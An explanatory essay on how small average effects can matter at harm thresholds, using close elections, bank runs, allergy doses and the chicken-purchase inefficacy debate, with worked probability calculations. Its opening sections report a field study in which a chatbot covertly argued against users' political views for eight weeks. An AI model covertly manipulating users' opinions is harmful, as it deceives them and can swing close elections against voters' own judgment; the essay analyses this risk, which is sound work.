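# Assessing harms when small average effects matter only at decisive thresholds

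## What is a harm threshold, and why can a small average effect matter?

Researchers who test whether an AI system is dangerous usually report an average effect, which is the mean difference an intervention makes across everyone in a study. For example, a chatbot might shift opinion on a policy by one point, or novices with a chatbot's help might finish a laboratory task slightly more often than novices without it. For many harms, the average effect is a fair guide to how much to worry, because twice the effect does about twice the damage. Other harms happen all at once or not at all. An election has one winner whether the lead is ten votes or ten million, and a bank with nervous depositors stays open until the day it can't pay them. A harm threshold is the point at which a real-world outcome changes abruptly, such as 50% of the vote in a two-way race.

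A field experiment from November 2026 illustrates the difference between the two ways of thinking. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue covertly against its users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. This moved those opinions by about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The title describes this as "little effect", but near the end of the paper they write that "effects of this size could matter in a close election". Both statements can be true, because the title describes the size of the effect, while whether it changes an election result depends on how close the vote already was.

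The margin is the distance between the current state and the harm threshold. In a two-way vote, it is the lead in percentage points. Scott Colom won Mississippi's Senate race in November 2026 by 49.24% to 48.66%, a margin of 0.58 points or 5,611 votes, according to *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* (Higham, 2026). Each voter who switches from the leader to the rival cuts the lead by two votes, so 2,806 such voters, about 0.3% of the turnout, would have reversed the result.

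A vote, push or contribution is decisive if the outcome would not have crossed the threshold without it. *After a recount, NH House seat decided by a single vote* (Wisniewski, 2026) reports that Vivian Marie Hall first finished three votes short of a seat in the New Hampshire House of Representatives, then won it by one vote after a recount. Removing any one of Hall's votes would have produced a tie, so every one of them was decisive. If Hall had won by two, none of them would have been. Being decisive is therefore different from having a share of the result, since everyone who voted for Hall was decisive at once. Such finishes do happen in small districts. *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Boston Globe count of four incoming members of that chamber who won by one vote.

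The size of an effect also depends on reach, the share of the relevant population that an influence gets to. Velez and colleagues paid participants to use a covert chatbot, yet four in ten of those assigned to it never received its message. Reach would be even lower in a real electorate, because no chatbot has every voter as a user. If a tenth of voters use it, an average effect of one point among users becomes a tenth of a point in the vote.

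### Harm in proportion and harm in a step

Compare a scam that costs each victim $100 with a covert persuasion campaign in a House race, such as the one in Nebraska's 1st district in November 2026. The winner of that race led by 8,866 votes, according to the unofficial tallies in The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority*. Suppose the campaign gets some of the winner's voters to switch to the runner-up.

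| People affected | Total loss from the scam | Original winner's lead after the switches | Who takes the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 8,866 | Original winner |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 6,866 | Original winner |
| 4,000 | $400,000 | 866 | Original winner |
| 5,000 | $500,000 | −1,134 | Runner-up |
| 8,000 | $800,000 | −7,134 | Runner-up |

Losses from the scam rise in proportion to the number of victims. In the election, the first 4,433 switched votes don't change who wins the seat, the 4,434th does, and the rest, up to 8,000, make no further difference. Whichever party wins, the harm is that a hidden campaign has picked the winner in place of the voters' own judgment.

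A one-point effect with full reach would mean about 2,540 switched votes in this district, well short of the 4,434 needed. In Minnesota's 1st district, where the same tallies show a gap of 322 votes, a one-point effect would mean about 3,260 switches, roughly 20 times the 162 needed. The same average effect would therefore change the result in Minnesota but not in Nebraska. Because nobody knows the final margin in advance, the quantity to estimate is the probability that the shift will be larger than the margin.

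### Four kinds of threshold

A vote is the simplest case because it has a single line, which a rule sets in advance and everyone can see. People can still be unsure which side of the line the count has landed on. In New Hampshire's 1974 Senate race, Higham recounts, the first count put Louis Wyman ahead by 355 votes, a recount put John Durkin ahead by 10, and another put Wyman ahead by two. After a challenge in the Senate, the state held a new election, which Durkin won by 27,000 votes. The counting errors were far bigger than the margin, and the final safeguard was to hold the election again. Fixed lines often come with safeguards like that, so the closest results also get the most scrutiny.

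Bank runs are possible because banks lend out most of what their customers deposit and keep only a fraction in cash. A bank with cash for ten of every hundred deposits can pay the first ten customers who ask, and on an ordinary day fewer than ten do. But once customers suspect that others are about to withdraw, each has a reason to get there first. Each withdrawal then makes the bank more likely to fail and gives others more reason to withdraw. This is a cascade, meaning that each person's change makes the next person's more likely. The harm threshold is the point past which the cascade continues without further pushing. It shifts with what depositors believe about one another, so a rumor that would have no effect in a calm week can start a run when depositors are already nervous. A bank run therefore involves more uncertainty than a vote, because neither the threshold nor the distance to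 it is on public record.

Some harms have a different threshold for each person. For peanut allergy, allergists use eliciting doses, the amounts expected to cause objective symptoms (signs that an observer can see) in a given share of allergic people. Among Dutch children with the allergy, *A Food, a Bite, a Sip* gives 4.42 mg of peanut protein as the dose at which 10% react and 67.3 mg, about fifteen times as much, as the dose at which half do. *Using data from food challenges to inform management of consumers*, a review covering 3,151 participants, found that one person's threshold could also vary by as much as a thousandfold between tests.

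If a thousand allergic people eat the dose at which 5% react, around 50 will have objective symptoms, according to figures in *Peanut Can Be Used as a Reference Allergen for Hazard Characterization*. Of those 50, 4.5%, or about two people, will have anaphylaxis, a severe reaction that can kill. About a third of the thousand will notice something, nearly always mild and brief. An average severity score for the whole group would look reassuring but would poorly describe what happened to the two people with anaphylaxis. Each person's harm begins abruptly at a particular dose, but that dose varies so much between people that the total harm rises smoothly as the dose increases, with no single threshold for the population. No dose above zero is certain to be safe for everyone, and *Molecular Determinants of IgE-Mediated Food Allergenicity* warns against reading eliciting doses as such a guarantee.

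The last kind is a chain in which every step must succeed. Suppose a burglar has to get past a gate, a lock, an alarm, a guard dog and a safe, with a 50% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the burglar succeeds about 3.1% of the time (0.5^5). Raising the chance to 60% at every step raises the success rate to 7.8%, two and a half times as high, while raising it at only one step gives 3.75%. If the burglar has no way to open the safe, help with the other four steps adds nothing. A complex attack, such as building a biological weapon or disabling a power grid, has the same structure, with more and harder steps. A modest improvement at every step can therefore multiply the risk, but a large improvement at one step may not change it if another step remains impossible. Researchers can't tell which case applies from a study that measures only one step.

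### Lines in the world and lines in a policy

AI companies and regulators also use the word "threshold", but with a different meaning. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in a policy or law, at which a developer must take stated precautions. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the developer may proceed if the model's capabilities are below the threshold or if adequate safety measures are in place. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the threshold where access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists identifying such levels first among its core components.

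Capability thresholds and harm thresholds are easy to confuse, but a model can pass a capability threshold without anyone coming to harm, because nobody misuses it or because other defenses hold. If an election or a bank is already close to a harm threshold, even a model well below every capability threshold can push it over. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk" in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It also describes policies that start with a set of intolerable outcomes and the scenarios by which misuse of a model could produce them. Capability thresholds remain the most common type, largely because a developer can test what a model is able to do much more easily than it can estimate the model's effects in the world.

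### Two opposite errors

A small average effect can still matter when many people are affected. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a version of this point in a short letter, Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*. He was replying to writers who held that someone trying to do the most good should ignore very tiny chances, and so had no reason to vote. Parfit took an estimate that one vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, in a country of 200 million people. If the better candidate's victory would bring the average American a net benefit *B*, the expected benefit of the vote is 200 million × *B* ÷ 100 million, or 2*B*. Voting is then worthwhile whenever *B* is more than half the burden of voting, measured in time and trouble. The large number of people affected roughly offsets the small chance. Parfit also argued that a nuclear engineer would hardly be irrational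 to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even if the same chance of killing one person deserves no thought.

The argument depends on a defensible estimate of the chance that one vote decides the outcome. Parfit conceded that this chance is hard to estimate and that patterns of votes aren't all equally likely. In a lopsided race, the chance could be so small that the size of the population no longer makes up for it.

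Small averages can also mislead because a study usually measures only a small part of a person's exposure. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that one campaign advertisement is a tiny share of the political messages a person meets in a lifetime, so persuasion could have shaped most of what that person believes even if the effect per advertisement is negligible. But measuring the effect of one advertisement does not establish that the total effect is large.

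The opposite error is to treat an effect as alarming merely because it could be decisive. Nearly any effect could be, if the margin were small enough. This reasoning is especially persuasive when the outcome is frightening. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, drew on experiments with electric shocks and arsenic, and on public reactions to hazardous waste and anthrax, to argue that people feeling strong emotion pay little attention to how unlikely the feared event is. A stolen election or an engineered epidemic is the sort of outcome that would provoke this reaction.

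Psychologists have already argued about whether small effects in their own field matter. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues examined the 48 papers that had by then cited a well-known defense of small effects. Of these, 31 cited it to justify the importance of some effect size, and none of the 48 considered any counterarguments. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* warns of a "blanket justification" for the importance of every small effect.

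People often support that justification with a 1985 calculation by the psychologist Robert Abelson. A baseball player's batting skill explains only about 0.3% of the variation in the result of a single at-bat, yet over many at-bats skill matters a great deal. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, showed why few effects behave like this one. Abelson measured skill by the batting average, which is itself the long-run result, so once luck cancels out, skill must explain 100% of the variation. If an influence instead accounts for 1% of the variation in a single outcome, other lasting causes for 49%, and luck for 50%, then removing the luck raises the influence's share to only one part in 50, or 2%. If the influence comes and goes, its long-run share can even shrink.

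Anvari and colleagues ask anyone who calls an effect important or unimportant to name the mechanisms that would enlarge it outside the study and those that would shrink it, and to explain why one set should outweigh the other. They note that repetition, spread from person to person and scale can enlarge an effect, while habituation, deliberate resistance and the tendency of some systems to return to their earlier state can shrink it. For a covertly slanted chatbot, that means saying how many voters it reaches, whether users get used to the slant or notice it and leave, whether the shift lasts until polling day, and how likely the margin is to be thin enough for the shift to decide the result.

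## How is a small shift turned into a chance of crossing the threshold?

Suppose a hidden campaign moves some voters from candidate A to candidate B in a two-way race. Without the campaign, A's margin over B would be *X* percentage points, and the campaign reduces it by *m* points. If *X* is negative, A would have lost anyway, and if *X* is greater than *m*, A still wins. The campaign changes the winner only if *X* is between 0 and *m*, so the chance that it decides the election is the forecast probability that *X* falls in that range.

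A forecast is a curve over all the possible margins, and the area under the curve across any range is the probability of landing there. The height of the curve, *f*, is its density, meaning the probability per point of margin. Across a narrow strip the height barely changes, so the strip is nearly a rectangle of height *f*(0) and width *m*:

chance of changing the result ≈ *f*(0) × *m*

The density at the threshold, *f*(0), is the forecast probability per point of margin, measured at a margin of zero. Multiplying it by the shift in the margin, *m*, gives the chance of crossing the threshold, and multiplying that chance by the size of the harm, *H*, gives the expected harm, *f*(0) × *m* × *H*. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so one switch per thousand voters shifts it by 0.2 points.

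### A worked example

Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the margin lands within 4 points of the expected lead about two-thirds of the time. This spread is realistic because Neyman (2024), in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, found that a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points fits well with the margins in the states that tipped recent US presidential elections. If the expected lead is *L* and the standard deviation is *s*, the density at zero is exp(−*L*²/2*s*²) ÷ (*s*√(2π)). For the last column below, suppose the wrong result would do $1 billion of harm.

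| Expected lead | Density at the threshold, per point | Chance that a 0.2-point shift changes the result | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.97% | 2.0% | $20 million |
| 8 points | 1.35% | 0.27% | $2.7 million |
| 16 points | 0.0033% | 0.0007% | about $6,700 |

Raising the lead from zero to eight points cuts the chance about sevenfold, and raising it from eight to sixteen cuts it about a further four-hundredfold. Doubling the shift only doubles the chance. An analyst who is unsure about both will usually learn more by estimating the lead more precisely.

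The formula fails when *m* is large compared with the spread of the forecast. In the level race, it would give a 12-point shift a 120% chance of changing the result. The true figure is just under 50%, because B would have won half the time anyway. The formula also fails when the density changes fast near zero, as it does when zero is far out in the tail of the bell curve. With an expected lead of 16 points and a shift of 4, the formula gives 0.013%, but the area of the strip is 0.13%, ten times as much, because the curve is 33 times as high at a margin of 4 as at a margin of 0. For a bell curve, the formula is safe when *m* is small compared with both *s* and *s*²/*L*. Otherwise, the area itself is needed, which any statistics package can compute.

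### One vote, and what recounts do to it

When one of *n* voters switches sides, the margin moves by 200/*n* points. In the level race above, the chance that the switch decides the outcome is therefore 0.0997 × 200/*n*, or about 20/*n*. With a million voters, that is 1 in 50,000. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) write the same rule as the density of a candidate's vote share at 50%, divided by *n*. They call a vote decisive if the outcome depends on whether it goes to A or to B. Voting instead of staying at home moves the margin by one vote rather than two, so it is half as likely to change the outcome.

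Recounts and court challenges don't change the estimated effect of one vote, although people often object that they prevent any single vote from deciding a large election. An appendix to the 2004 paper shows why. Suppose the winner is in doubt whenever the count falls within a range 1,000 votes wide, and A's chance of ending up with the seat rises evenly from zero at one edge to 100% at the other. One more vote for A within that range adds a tenth of a percentage point to A's chance, instead of turning defeat into victory. But the count is about 1,000 times as likely to fall somewhere in the range as on one particular number, so the two factors cancel and the vote's overall effect on A's chance is the same as with a sharp threshold. The rise doesn't have to be even, because the small gains across the range must add up to 100% however they are distributed.

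The argument requires a forecast that is roughly flat across the gray zone. In the paper's example, the result is in doubt within half a point of 50%, and the forecast is accurate only to about 2 points. Real disputes usually meet this requirement easily. In the 1974 New Hampshire race, successive counts differed by a few hundred votes, a far narrower range than any pre-election forecast could resolve.

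### The 2008 election

A US presidential candidate wins by collecting electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to one candidate. A voter is therefore decisive only if their state is tied and the national race is close enough for that state's electoral votes to decide the winner. No presidential election has ever come down to one vote, so the chance can't be estimated by counting past cases. In *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) used forecasts instead. They put the chance at about 1 in 10 million for a close election such as 1992, with roughly tenfold differences among states.

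Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, did the same for Barack Obama's race against John McCain, using a poll-based forecast from 24 October 2008. They simulated the election 10,000 times in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The simulations included a national swing, so the states tended to move together. For each state they then took two steps:

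1. They counted how often the other states left the race close enough for this state's electoral votes to settle it.
2. Within those simulations only, they took the average and the spread of the state's margin in votes, fitted a curve, and read off its height at zero.

The chance that one vote decides the presidency is the chance that the state's electoral votes are necessary to win, multiplied by the chance of a tie in the state if they are. This came to about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 60 million for an average voter, and closer to 1 in a billion in New York, California and Texas. New Hampshire, a small state, had less than a 1% chance of being necessary, but a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie if it was. California, with 55 electoral votes, had an 18% chance of being necessary, but only a 1 in 100 million chance of a tie if it was.

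The method also works for larger shifts. New Mexico had a 1.2% chance of being critical to the national result. If it was critical, persuading 500 voters there to switch would have had a 1.3% chance of flipping the state. Multiplying the two gives about a 1 in 6,000 chance of changing the national result.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin used a *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve and so gives large shocks more probability. Replacing the bell curve changed the estimate for Ohio only from 3.4 to 3.1 in 100 million, but it raised the estimate for the District of Columbia, which is overwhelmingly Democratic, from 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹². Any reasonable curve gives about the same density close to a threshold, but far from it the estimate depends mostly on which curve was chosen. In that case, it is more useful to ask whether there is a buffer, meaning slack that absorbs small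 changes.

Estimates also change with the forecast. When the forecaster pakremp repeated the calculation for the 2016 election, the chance was about 1 in 1 million in New Hampshire and Colorado, ten times the 2008 figure, and 1 in 7 billion in California. For 2024, Neyman started from Nate Silver's forecast, in which one extra point for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania raised her chance of winning the presidency from 47.7% to 49.6%. The formula gives nearly the same increase, about 2 percentage points. Silver's forecast had Pennsylvania almost tied with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so the probability density at a zero margin was about 7.5% per point, and Neyman estimated that a near-tie there would decide the national race 25 to 30% of the time. One point was 68,000 votes, so the chance per additional vote was about 1 in 3.4 million. A week before polling day, with the race still close,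 Neyman redid the estimate and got about 1 in 1 million.

Neyman was arguing against using the narrow margins of past elections to estimate a vote's chance of deciding the next one. Those margins show how large a shift would have changed the result, but nobody knows beforehand that a race will be so close, or where. Joe Biden won in 2020 by a combined 42,918 votes in three states, and several other recent elections were nearly as tight, which can make a swing-state vote seem to have something like a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the next election. Like the 2,806 switches that would have reversed Mississippi's Senate race, Biden's margin was known only after the fact. A campaigner who followed the best forecast in August 2016 might have gone to New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

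### A floor under the probability

For most thresholds, no set of 10,000 simulations is available. *Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) derives a lower limit on the chance that one vote is decisive, using only the number of voters *n* and the underdog's chance of winning *p*. The limit applies to a simple two-candidate majority vote and assumes only that the forecast of a candidate's vote share has a single peak.

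The curve has a single peak, so on at least one side of 50% it never falls as you move from the edge to the center. That side contains all the outcomes in which one particular candidate wins, so its total probability is at least *p*. It also contains about *n*/2 possible vote counts. A tie is at least as likely as any of these counts, so it is at least as likely as their average, which is at least *p* ÷ (*n*/2). The chance that a vote is decisive is therefore at least 2*p*/*n*.

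This floor is 1/*n* when the candidates are evenly matched, 1/(5*n*) when the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and 1/(50*n*) when the underdog has a 1% chance. For a two-thirds majority, the longer side has 2*n*/3 possible counts, so the floor drops to 1.5*p*/*n*. By the same reasoning, the density is at least *p*/100 per point of margin. If the underdog has a 10% chance, a 0.2-point shift toward the underdog therefore has at least a 0.02% chance of changing the result.

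This floor is very cautious because Ord's worst case treats a candidate winning every vote as no less likely than a tie. In the level race of the worked example, a vote's chance of being decisive is about 20/*n*, not 1/*n*. The floor also doesn't rule out tiny probabilities. Gelman, in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), welcomed the proof but pointed out in the comments that California's chance of a tie is far below 1 in 20 million, which is roughly one divided by its number of voters. This is consistent with the floor because the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning.

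Barnett (2020) had already published a similar argument in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, though Ord reached this one independently. Barnett assumes that the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share, which is a weaker version of the single-peak assumption. Barnett also assumes that a leader who fails to win a majority has at least an even chance of finishing within ten points of the opponent. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, the leader then has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains *n*/20 possible counts, and a tie is at least as likely as any other, so the probability of a tie is at least 5% ÷ (*n*/20), or 1/*n*. In general, if the underdog's chance is *p*, the lower bound is 10*p*/*n*, five times Ord's.

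The second assumption looks safe. Barnett found 12 upsets in US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, and in 11 of them the leader lost by less than ten points. The 1/*n* chance allowed Barnett to revive Parfit's case for voting, but on the stricter condition that the average benefit is more than twice the cost of voting.

### What if the forecast has two peaks?

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, dispute the assumption that the forecast has a single peak. Polls might put the leader on 52% but miss a group of voters, so that the true figure is nearer 48%. A terrorist attack on the eve of the vote, or a guru whose followers vote as instructed, could also move 4% of the electorate at once. The forecast then has peaks at 52% and 48%, with a dip at 50%, where the tie would be. In another of their cases, the closeness of the race itself undermines the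 assumption, because polls showing a tight race bring out a minority group that usually stays at home.

These cases are plausible. Liron and Enoch cite research on late swings and the 2016 US polls, which included too few white voters without college degrees. Their most direct example is Silver's forecast for the 2014 Senate elections, in which Republicans were most likely to end up with 52 seats but more likely to have 49 or 50 than 51. This evidence is weaker because it concerns seats across many contests, whereas Barnett's assumption concerns vote shares in one. Barnett replied in correspondence that such lumps in the probabilities are probably rare and small, that they may cancel out, and that voters seldom know where the lumps are. Liron and Enoch answered that this was speculation and that a voter may know quite a lot about a particular local race. Neither side had data on how often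 the assumption fails.

Ord's essay gives a better reply, which is to split the two-peaked forecast into two scenarios with one peak each. If the trailing candidate has a 5% chance of winning in each scenario, a vote has at least a 1/(10*n*) chance of being decisive in each, and therefore at least that chance overall.

Putting numbers on the 52% and 48% example makes this reply stronger. If the two scenarios are equally likely and each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points of vote share (4 points of margin), they combine into one broad, flat-topped peak with no dip. If the standard deviation is 1 point, there is a real dip, but a vote's chance of being decisive is still about 5/*n*. That chance falls below 1/*n* only if the standard deviation within each scenario is under about 0.7 points. The state forecasts discussed by Gelman, Katz and Bafumi had typical errors of about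 3.5%. Liron and Enoch are right that the assumption can fail, but in a large election its failure seldom changes the answer much. It could matter more on a small committee where one bloc votes together and everyone else's vote is known.

### Coin flips and common shifts

Some estimates are much lower. Barnett and Ord both examine an example from a 2011 book by the philosopher Jason Brennan, in which 122,293,322 voters each have an independent 50.5% chance of choosing the better candidate. The chance that one vote is decisive is then less than 1 in 10^2,659. Even if the right result were worth $33 billion, the vote's expected value would be about $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰.

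The problem is the assumption that votes are independent. When *n* people each flip a coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 50/√*n* percentage points, because individual outcomes largely cancel out. For 122 million voters, that is 0.0045 points. If each voter has a 50.5% chance of backing the leading candidate, the expected share is about 110 standard deviations above the 50% threshold, and the density at the threshold is almost zero. If each voter's chance is exactly 50%, the density peaks at the threshold and a vote has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being decisive. The model is useless for estimating risk because a difference of half a percentage point changes its answer by more than 2,650 orders of magnitude.

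The coin-flip model's other predictions are just as bad. It gives a candidate polling at 49.5% a chance of winning or tying below 1 in 10^2,652, so upsets would never happen in large elections. Ord mentions the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where, with about 2.5 million voters, a single vote in one province decided control of the upper house. Brennan, in *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020), accepted that the coin-flip estimates are too low, and noted that higher estimates also raise the expected harm of voting badly. If a well-cast vote in a swing state is worth $50,000 to society in expectation, a badly cast one does $50,000 of expected harm.

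The model leaves out the common shift, a change that moves many people the same way at once and so does not average out. A recession or a scandal, for example, makes millions of voters a little less likely to back the governing party, and adding more voters doesn't dilute the effect because they are affected too. Suppose the common shift has a standard deviation of 2 points of vote share. With a million voters, the independent noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 points. Independent sources of spread combine as squares, so the total is √(2² + 0.05²), or 2.0006. With 100 million voters it is even closer to 2. The width of the forecast, and with it the density at the threshold, therefore hardly depends on the size of the electorate, so a vote's chance of being decisive falls roughly as 1/*n*.

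Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested this on election results. If votes were independent coin flips, typical margins would shrink as the number of voters *n* to the power −0.5, and California, with 38 times as many voters as Vermont, would have about a sixth of Vermont's spread. In state results for presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16. It was also closer to 0 than to −0.5 in the state legislatures, congressional races and European national elections they examined. To remove the common shifts, they subtracted each year's national swing from the results in every congressional district and shuffled the districts at random among the states. The power became −0.494, almost exactly the coin-flip value. Real electorates fall between independent votes and entirely shared shifts, as Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*,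 showed with models in which voters who are closer together vote more alike.

The same distinction applies to the push itself. Suppose a chatbot changes the vote of one in a thousand people in an electorate of a million. If all 1,000 switches favor the same candidate, the margin moves by 0.2 points, as in the worked example. If each of the same 1,000 switches is equally likely to go either way, one candidate typically gains a net of about 32 switches, which moves the margin by 0.006 points.

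## When is a small contribution too far from the threshold to matter?

The estimates so far all start from a forecast of the margin. For most collective harms, nobody publishes one, but the philosophers Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have each argued that an individual doesn't need one. Their example is a shopper who buys a factory-farmed chicken and wonders whether one purchase can affect how many birds a huge industry raises.

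*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (Budolfson 2018) quotes a passage in which Norcross imagines 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year. The industry wouldn't react if one person gave up chicken, but it would have to if enough people did. Suppose it cuts production each time another 10,000 people stop. Each group of 10,000 then spares 250,000 birds a year. One person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a group, so the expected saving is 250,000 ÷ 10,000 = 25 birds a year, the same number that person used to eat. Norcross calls the 10,000 a guess and says the true number isn't important.

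Kagan's chicken example shows why a small contribution might not be too far from the threshold to matter. If every *T*th purchase triggers an order for another *T* chickens, a buyer has a 1 in *T* chance of causing *T* chickens to suffer. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one chicken suffering, whatever the batch size, which is also the average effect per purchase. Singer likewise treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens as equal to the certainty of saving ten.

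This takes the probability from the batch size alone, which in effect assumes that the shopper is equally likely to be at any point between one threshold and the next.

### Richard's T-shirts

In Budolfson's counterexample, a man called Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement. The shirts cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 at the start of every month, although he has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbor buys the leftovers and burns them in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next one, so the 18,001st sale is a real threshold that adds 5,000 shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000 shirts, so buying one shirt should lead Richard to print one more on average.

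Budolfson puts the true figure at "essentially zero" without calculating it. Suppose that other people's purchases follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, which puts about 95% of months inside Richard's usual range. One more purchase is decisive only if the others buy exactly 18,000 shirts, six standard deviations above the mean. The probability is about 1 in 82 billion. Multiplying it by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of 0.00000006 of a shirt, about 16 million times smaller than the average effect of one shirt. The other rows below change only the forecast.

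| Expected sales | Standard deviation | Chance that one purchase is decisive | Expected extra shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 500 | 1 in 82 billion | 0.00000006 |
| 15,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 226,000 | 0.02 |
| 17,000 | 500 | 1 in 9,300 | 0.54 |
| 18,000 | 500 | 1 in 1,250 | 4.0 |

The average effect of one shirt can be too low an estimate as well as too high. A buyer who knows that sales are running at about 18,000 should expect to add four shirts. In the top row, far from the threshold, the choice of curve matters again. A *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom, centered and scaled the same way, raises the expected effect there to 0.012 of a shirt, roughly 200,000 times the original figure. But that is still only about a hundredth of the average effect, so Budolfson's point still holds.

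### Does waste show that the threshold is far away?

Budolfson thinks that real supply chains resemble Richard's basement. Supermarkets and wholesalers sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and this slack forms a buffer at every stage between the shopper and the farm. On this view, even small buffers will almost certainly absorb the effect of one purchase, as long as they are reliably there.

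The economist Steven McMullen and the philosopher Matthew Halteman dispute this in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018). They distinguish slack that customers use up from slack that is always present. An egg producer might refill a warehouse only when it is nearly empty, but the warehouse is then a large batch, which Kagan's argument already allows for. Other slack stays the same whatever customers do, because eliminating it would cost more than it saves. A shopper can't tell from either kind how close the next threshold is.

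Suppose Richard instead printed last month's sales plus 5,000. He would still burn about 5,000 shirts a month, but every extra sale would add exactly one shirt to the next print run. The expected effect of each sale would be millions of times larger because the buffer would move with demand. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) uses a similar example of two grocers, one of whom always orders a thousand more chickens than they expect to sell.

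Budolfson also argues that ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford to, so even a purchase that moved the price by a cent would hardly change the number of animals. McMullen and Halteman agree that most producers absorb a fall in price, but they argue that competition keeps some producers close to going out of business, and that these lose a contract or close. The average large chicken grower raises 329,000 birds a year, or about 900 a day. They estimate that if the smallest possible adjustment is to delay one grower's delivery by a day, a shopper has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds. This repeats Kagan's calculation with a realistic batch size, and it still assumes that the shopper could be anywhere in the cycle.

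They also point out that an unsold chicken stays in the shop's inventory and can affect the next order, or the one after that, whereas nobody can carry a surplus vote over to the next election. The point applies well beyond chickens, but Budolfson's example rules out such carryover by stipulating that Richard's shirts are so thin that they disintegrate after a month.

### How much uncertainty is enough?

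Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, explains that Richard's customers differ from ordinary shoppers because they know the sales record and the exact rule for printing more. A shopper may know that buffers exist but not where the resulting thresholds are, and Hedden doubts that industry experts know either. As people learn more about a threshold and about what others will do, the expected effect of their own act usually shrinks, because most people turn out to be nowhere near the threshold. For the rare person who is right at it, the expected effect rises sharply.

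How much uncertainty is needed depends on the gap between thresholds. Suppose there is a threshold every *T* purchases, each worth *T* units of production, and the forecast of total purchases is a bell curve. If its standard deviation is half of *T*, the expected effect of one purchase is within 1.5% of the average, wherever the forecast is centered. If the standard deviation is a quarter of *T*, the effect ranges from 0.43 to 1.6 times the average, depending on the center. At a tenth of *T*, which is Richard's situation, it ranges from almost nothing to four times the average.

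For chicken, Isaacs and colleagues assume a forecast of 9.6 billion birds a year in the United States, with a standard deviation of 10 million, which is 40 times the gap in Norcross's example. They cite an estimate that if people buy a million more chickens, producers raise only about 760,000 more, because higher prices put off other buyers. With this forecast, the total has at most about a 4% chance of falling within any given range of a million birds. They prove that one purchase must then add at least 0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 of a chicken in expectation, provided that a million purchases never add more than two million birds. The proof works even if production doesn't respond smoothly, but it assumes that knowing the total number of purchases wouldn't help predict how production would respond.

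They also answer the worry that one shopper's signal will get lost on the way to the farm. If only one signal in a hundred gets through, the effect of a million purchases falls by the same factor as the effect of one. Large changes in demand reliably change production, so the losses can't be that severe.

This is convincing for chickens. Kagan was wrong to think that thresholds alone settle the matter, but the evidence on demand largely supports his conclusion. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, however, judges the attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference to be unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. Hedden also concedes that someone who designs a system to keep demand well away from the thresholds, as Richard does, can make individual effects tiny even for people who know neither the demand nor the thresholds. Hedden sees little sign of this among thousands of competing farms.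 It is more plausible where one operator controls the whole system and deliberately keeps capacity in reserve.

### If a buffer defeats one person, does it defeat the group?

Budolfson's reasoning relies on demand being predictable. Chappell (2020), in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, questions whether anyone considering giving up meat on moral grounds can assume this, since other people may be hearing the same arguments and thinking of doing the same.

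Chappell also argues that a buffer large enough to stop an individual from making a difference will stop the relevant group too. Let *B* be the number of people needed to get through the buffer, and *C* the number who would change their behavior if they thought morality required it. If *B* is larger than *C*, the whole group would fail, so it is hardly paradoxical that no member has a reason to act. If *C* is at least as large as *B*, Chappell sees no reason to be especially confident that the buffer will hold.

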